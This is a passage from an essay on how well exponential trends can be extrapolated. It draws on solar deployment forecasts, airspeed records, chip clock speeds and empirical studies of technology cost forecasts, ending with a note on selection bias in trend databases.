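Solar power is the best-known case of forecasters expecting growth to level off too early. Business Insider describes a projection by the International Energy Agency (IEA) in which the world would add only about 50 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity a year. The IEA counted 634 GW of additions in 2025. Its 2022 outlook included a more ambitious scenario for reaching net-zero emissions, in which additions peaked at 657 GW a year in 2040, according to a column in pv magazine by researchers at LUT University in Finland. The industry group SolarPower Europe counted 664 GW in 2025, 15 years earlier.

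In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, Koomey compared the IEA's scenarios and concluded that they treated government policy as the main cause of solar growth, so if policy stayed the same, the amount of solar added each year did too. The IEA had not found a physical limit to growth. Koomey objected that the cost of solar panels had fallen by 20% to 25% with each doubling of total production, so decades of steady additions would have made panels much cheaper, which should have increased sales. He suspected that the IEA's model also contained arbitrary caps on solar's share of the electricity supply.

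Solar deployment no longer grows at the same rate every year, contrary to what Alexander writes. RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established* reports that annual additions grew 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. The IEA now expects them to fall by 14% in 2026, to 547 GW, the first fall in over a decade. The Norwegian report *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) attributes the expected fall mainly to China, which changed its electricity market in 2025 so that solar producers must sell their power at much lower market prices.

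This time some forecasters were too optimistic. In early 2025 the research firm BloombergNEF expected 753 GW of solar additions in 2026, according to pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026). By the end of November 2026 it had cut its forecast to 556 GW. The IEA was wrong for years about when growth would stop, but it had a point about the importance of policy. It expects additions of 632 GW in 2030, almost the same as in 2025, while SolarPower Europe expects 864 GW. The IEA's record gives some reason to doubt its forecast of another flat stretch. But it now has better evidence for one, because several large markets already have to switch panels off at times to protect the grid.

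The United Nations made a similar mistake about birth rates, expecting them to level off when they kept falling. In South Korea the rate fell from 1.24 children per woman in 2015 to 0.72 in 2023, before rising slightly to 0.75 in 2024. The only certain limit was zero, which was too far away to help predict when the fall would end.

In the first weeks of Covid-19, people knew much more about the limit to growth. The blog post *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* mentions news reports that it was too soon for alarm because the virus had infected only 300 people outside China. On 11 March 2020, the head of the World Health Organization said that cases outside China had risen 13-fold in two weeks, or doubled about every 3.8 days. At that pace, 300 cases become a million in 44 days. The world passed a million confirmed cases on 2 April, just under eight weeks after the count outside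 China reached 300.

Lindy's law would have been a poor guide here. The outbreak outside China was then less than four weeks old, so under the rule it had an even chance of ending within another four. Epidemiologists could do better because they knew that the virus passed easily between people and that almost nobody was immune. The ceiling, set by the world's population, was more than 20 doublings away. But growth slowed in the spring of 2020, long before cases reached that ceiling, because governments closed schools and businesses and people stayed at home. Knowing the ceiling helped forecasters see that growth could continue, but not predict when it would slow.

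### Growth that stopped

The first official airspeed record, in 1906, was 41 km/h. In 1976 an SR-71 spy plane set the record for jets at 3,530 km/h. The record doubled 6.4 times in those 70 years, or once every 11 years, as jet engines replaced propellers. Nobody has broken it in the 50 years since. Three more doublings at that rate would have taken aircraft to 28,000 km/h by about 2009, fast enough to go into orbit.

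Engineers knew that air severely heats fast aircraft and that each type of engine has a top speed. Alexander argues that a good engineer could have worked out the limit of the last type, and that a good economist could have seen that no country would pay for a successor. The engineer's part seems plausible, but the economist's is easier to see in hindsight, because a faster aircraft was physically possible. The X-15, a rocket plane launched from a bomber, reached more than 7,200 km/h in 1967. Growth stopped well below the physical limit, and where it stopped depended on what governments wanted to buy.

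Engineers foresaw the limit on the clock speed of computer chips. Intel's 8086 chip of 1978 ran at 5 million cycles a second, or 5 MHz, and its fastest Pentium 4 of 2004 ran at 3,800 MHz. Clock speed had doubled every 2.7 years. Another 20 years at that rate would have brought it to more than 600,000 MHz, but in 2024 Intel's fastest desktop chip reached 6,200 MHz, and only in short bursts.

The reason was heat. The power that a chip uses in switching is roughly proportional to

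C·V²·f

where C is the electrical capacity of the circuits that switch, V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. For decades, each generation of smaller transistors also needed less voltage, so designers could raise the clock speed without overheating the chip. By the early 2000s, lowering the voltage further made the transistors leak too much current. In 2001 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, warned that on existing trends chips would soon produce as much heat for their area as a nuclear reactor. Intel still announced a 4,000 MHz Pentium 4, then cancelled it in October 2004.

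The number of transistors on a chip kept growing, and designers used the extra ones to put several processors side by side. Extending Moore's law for transistors therefore gave the right forecast, but assuming that clock speed would keep up did not. In 2004, Lindy's law would have implied only a 4% chance that the 26-year-old trend in clock speed would end within a year. That doesn't count against the rule, since every trend that ends has a last year, and we picked this one because it ended. But someone who understood the formula for power could have made a much better forecast.

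### What larger samples show

Anyone can pick examples to suit either side, so studies of many technologies are better evidence. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected the costs and production volumes of 62 products, from beer to transistors. For various past dates, they fitted several rules to the data up to that date and compared the forecasts with actual later costs. A simple general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, did well. Wright's law, an equally simple rule in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles, did slightly better.

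Forecasts became steadily less accurate the further ahead they extended. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to predict that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two. For 2030 they predicted 2 cents, with an expected error of about a factor of five.

The two laws gave similar forecasts because production usually grew exponentially too. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law overestimated progress, the other usually did too, by a similar amount. Agreement between them is therefore weak support for a forecast. Their forecasts for solar power could now diverge because growth in capacity is slowing. Total capacity tripled in the four years to early 2026, doubling about every two and a half years, but at 600 GW a year the next doubling will take five years.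 If cost still falls 20% to 25% per doubling, the annual fall will shrink from about 10% to about 5%, whereas Moore's law predicts that it will stay the same.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how fast the errors should grow. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk, which moves by a steady amount each year plus a random shock that is never undone. If K is the typical size of a shock and the forecaster estimates the steady part from m years of data, the expected squared error τ years ahead is roughly

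K²·(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast is made, and the second from a small error in the estimated growth rate, which compounds every year. The two are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data go back, and beyond that the error in the growth rate is larger. METR's record is seven years long, so forecasts for the late 2030s depend mostly on how accurately the growth rate can be estimated from that record.

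When Farmer and Lafond tested more than 6,000 forecasts, the squared errors were about twice as large as this simple version predicts, because years of unusually fast progress tend to follow one another. The table allows for this and uses their estimate of K for solar panels, 0.15. A value of 2.0 means the true cost will typically be about twice or half the forecast.

| Years ahead | Typical error with 5 years of data | With 20 years of data |
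|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 1.3 | factor of 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 8.3 | 3.8 |

These results support extrapolating trends a few years ahead. Several trends in the data changed abruptly, but Farmer and Lafond conclude that such breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, although few records are long enough to test this.

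AI Impacts looked for breaks in the other direction, where progress suddenly jumps ahead of its trend. Its review of technological history found ten events that each brought more than a century of progress, at the earlier rate, in one step. For example, the first nuclear weapons made such a jump in the energy released per kilogram of explosive. We can't use the review to estimate how often these jumps happen, because the researchers chose many of the cases after someone had suggested that they contained one.

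### Trends that nobody recorded

The cost studies also have a selection problem. Nagy and colleagues included only products with at least ten years of data and no gaps. People rarely collect ten years of prices for a product that improved quickly for three years and then disappeared, so few such products would be in the sample. METR's seven-year record would also be too short to qualify.

To see how much this could matter, suppose that 1,000 products start to improve exponentially and that each has a 10% chance of stalling in any year. After ten years, 0.9¹⁰ × 1,000, or about 349, are still improving. If only those entered the database, a forecaster would find no trend that had failed in its first ten years, although about 651 had. The real bias is probably smaller, because Nagy and colleagues required ten years of data rather than ten years of growth. A product that stalled early could still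 qualify if someone kept recording its price.

Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because these showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole record. One was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by more than 10% a year. For several decades, experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known to leave nuclear power out, so the remaining 53 technologies make extrapolation look somewhat safer than it was.

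A fairer study would choose its trends from records made before anyone knew how they would turn out. Researchers could go through the trade journals of 1990, list every quantity that was growing by more than 30% a year, and follow each one until its growth stopped. If half of the trends that reached any given age went on to double it, Gott's rule would hold for growth trends, and Alexander's 22% would be a reasonable default for the chance that a seven-year-old trend ends within two years. If only 30% doubled their age, that chance would be about 35%.
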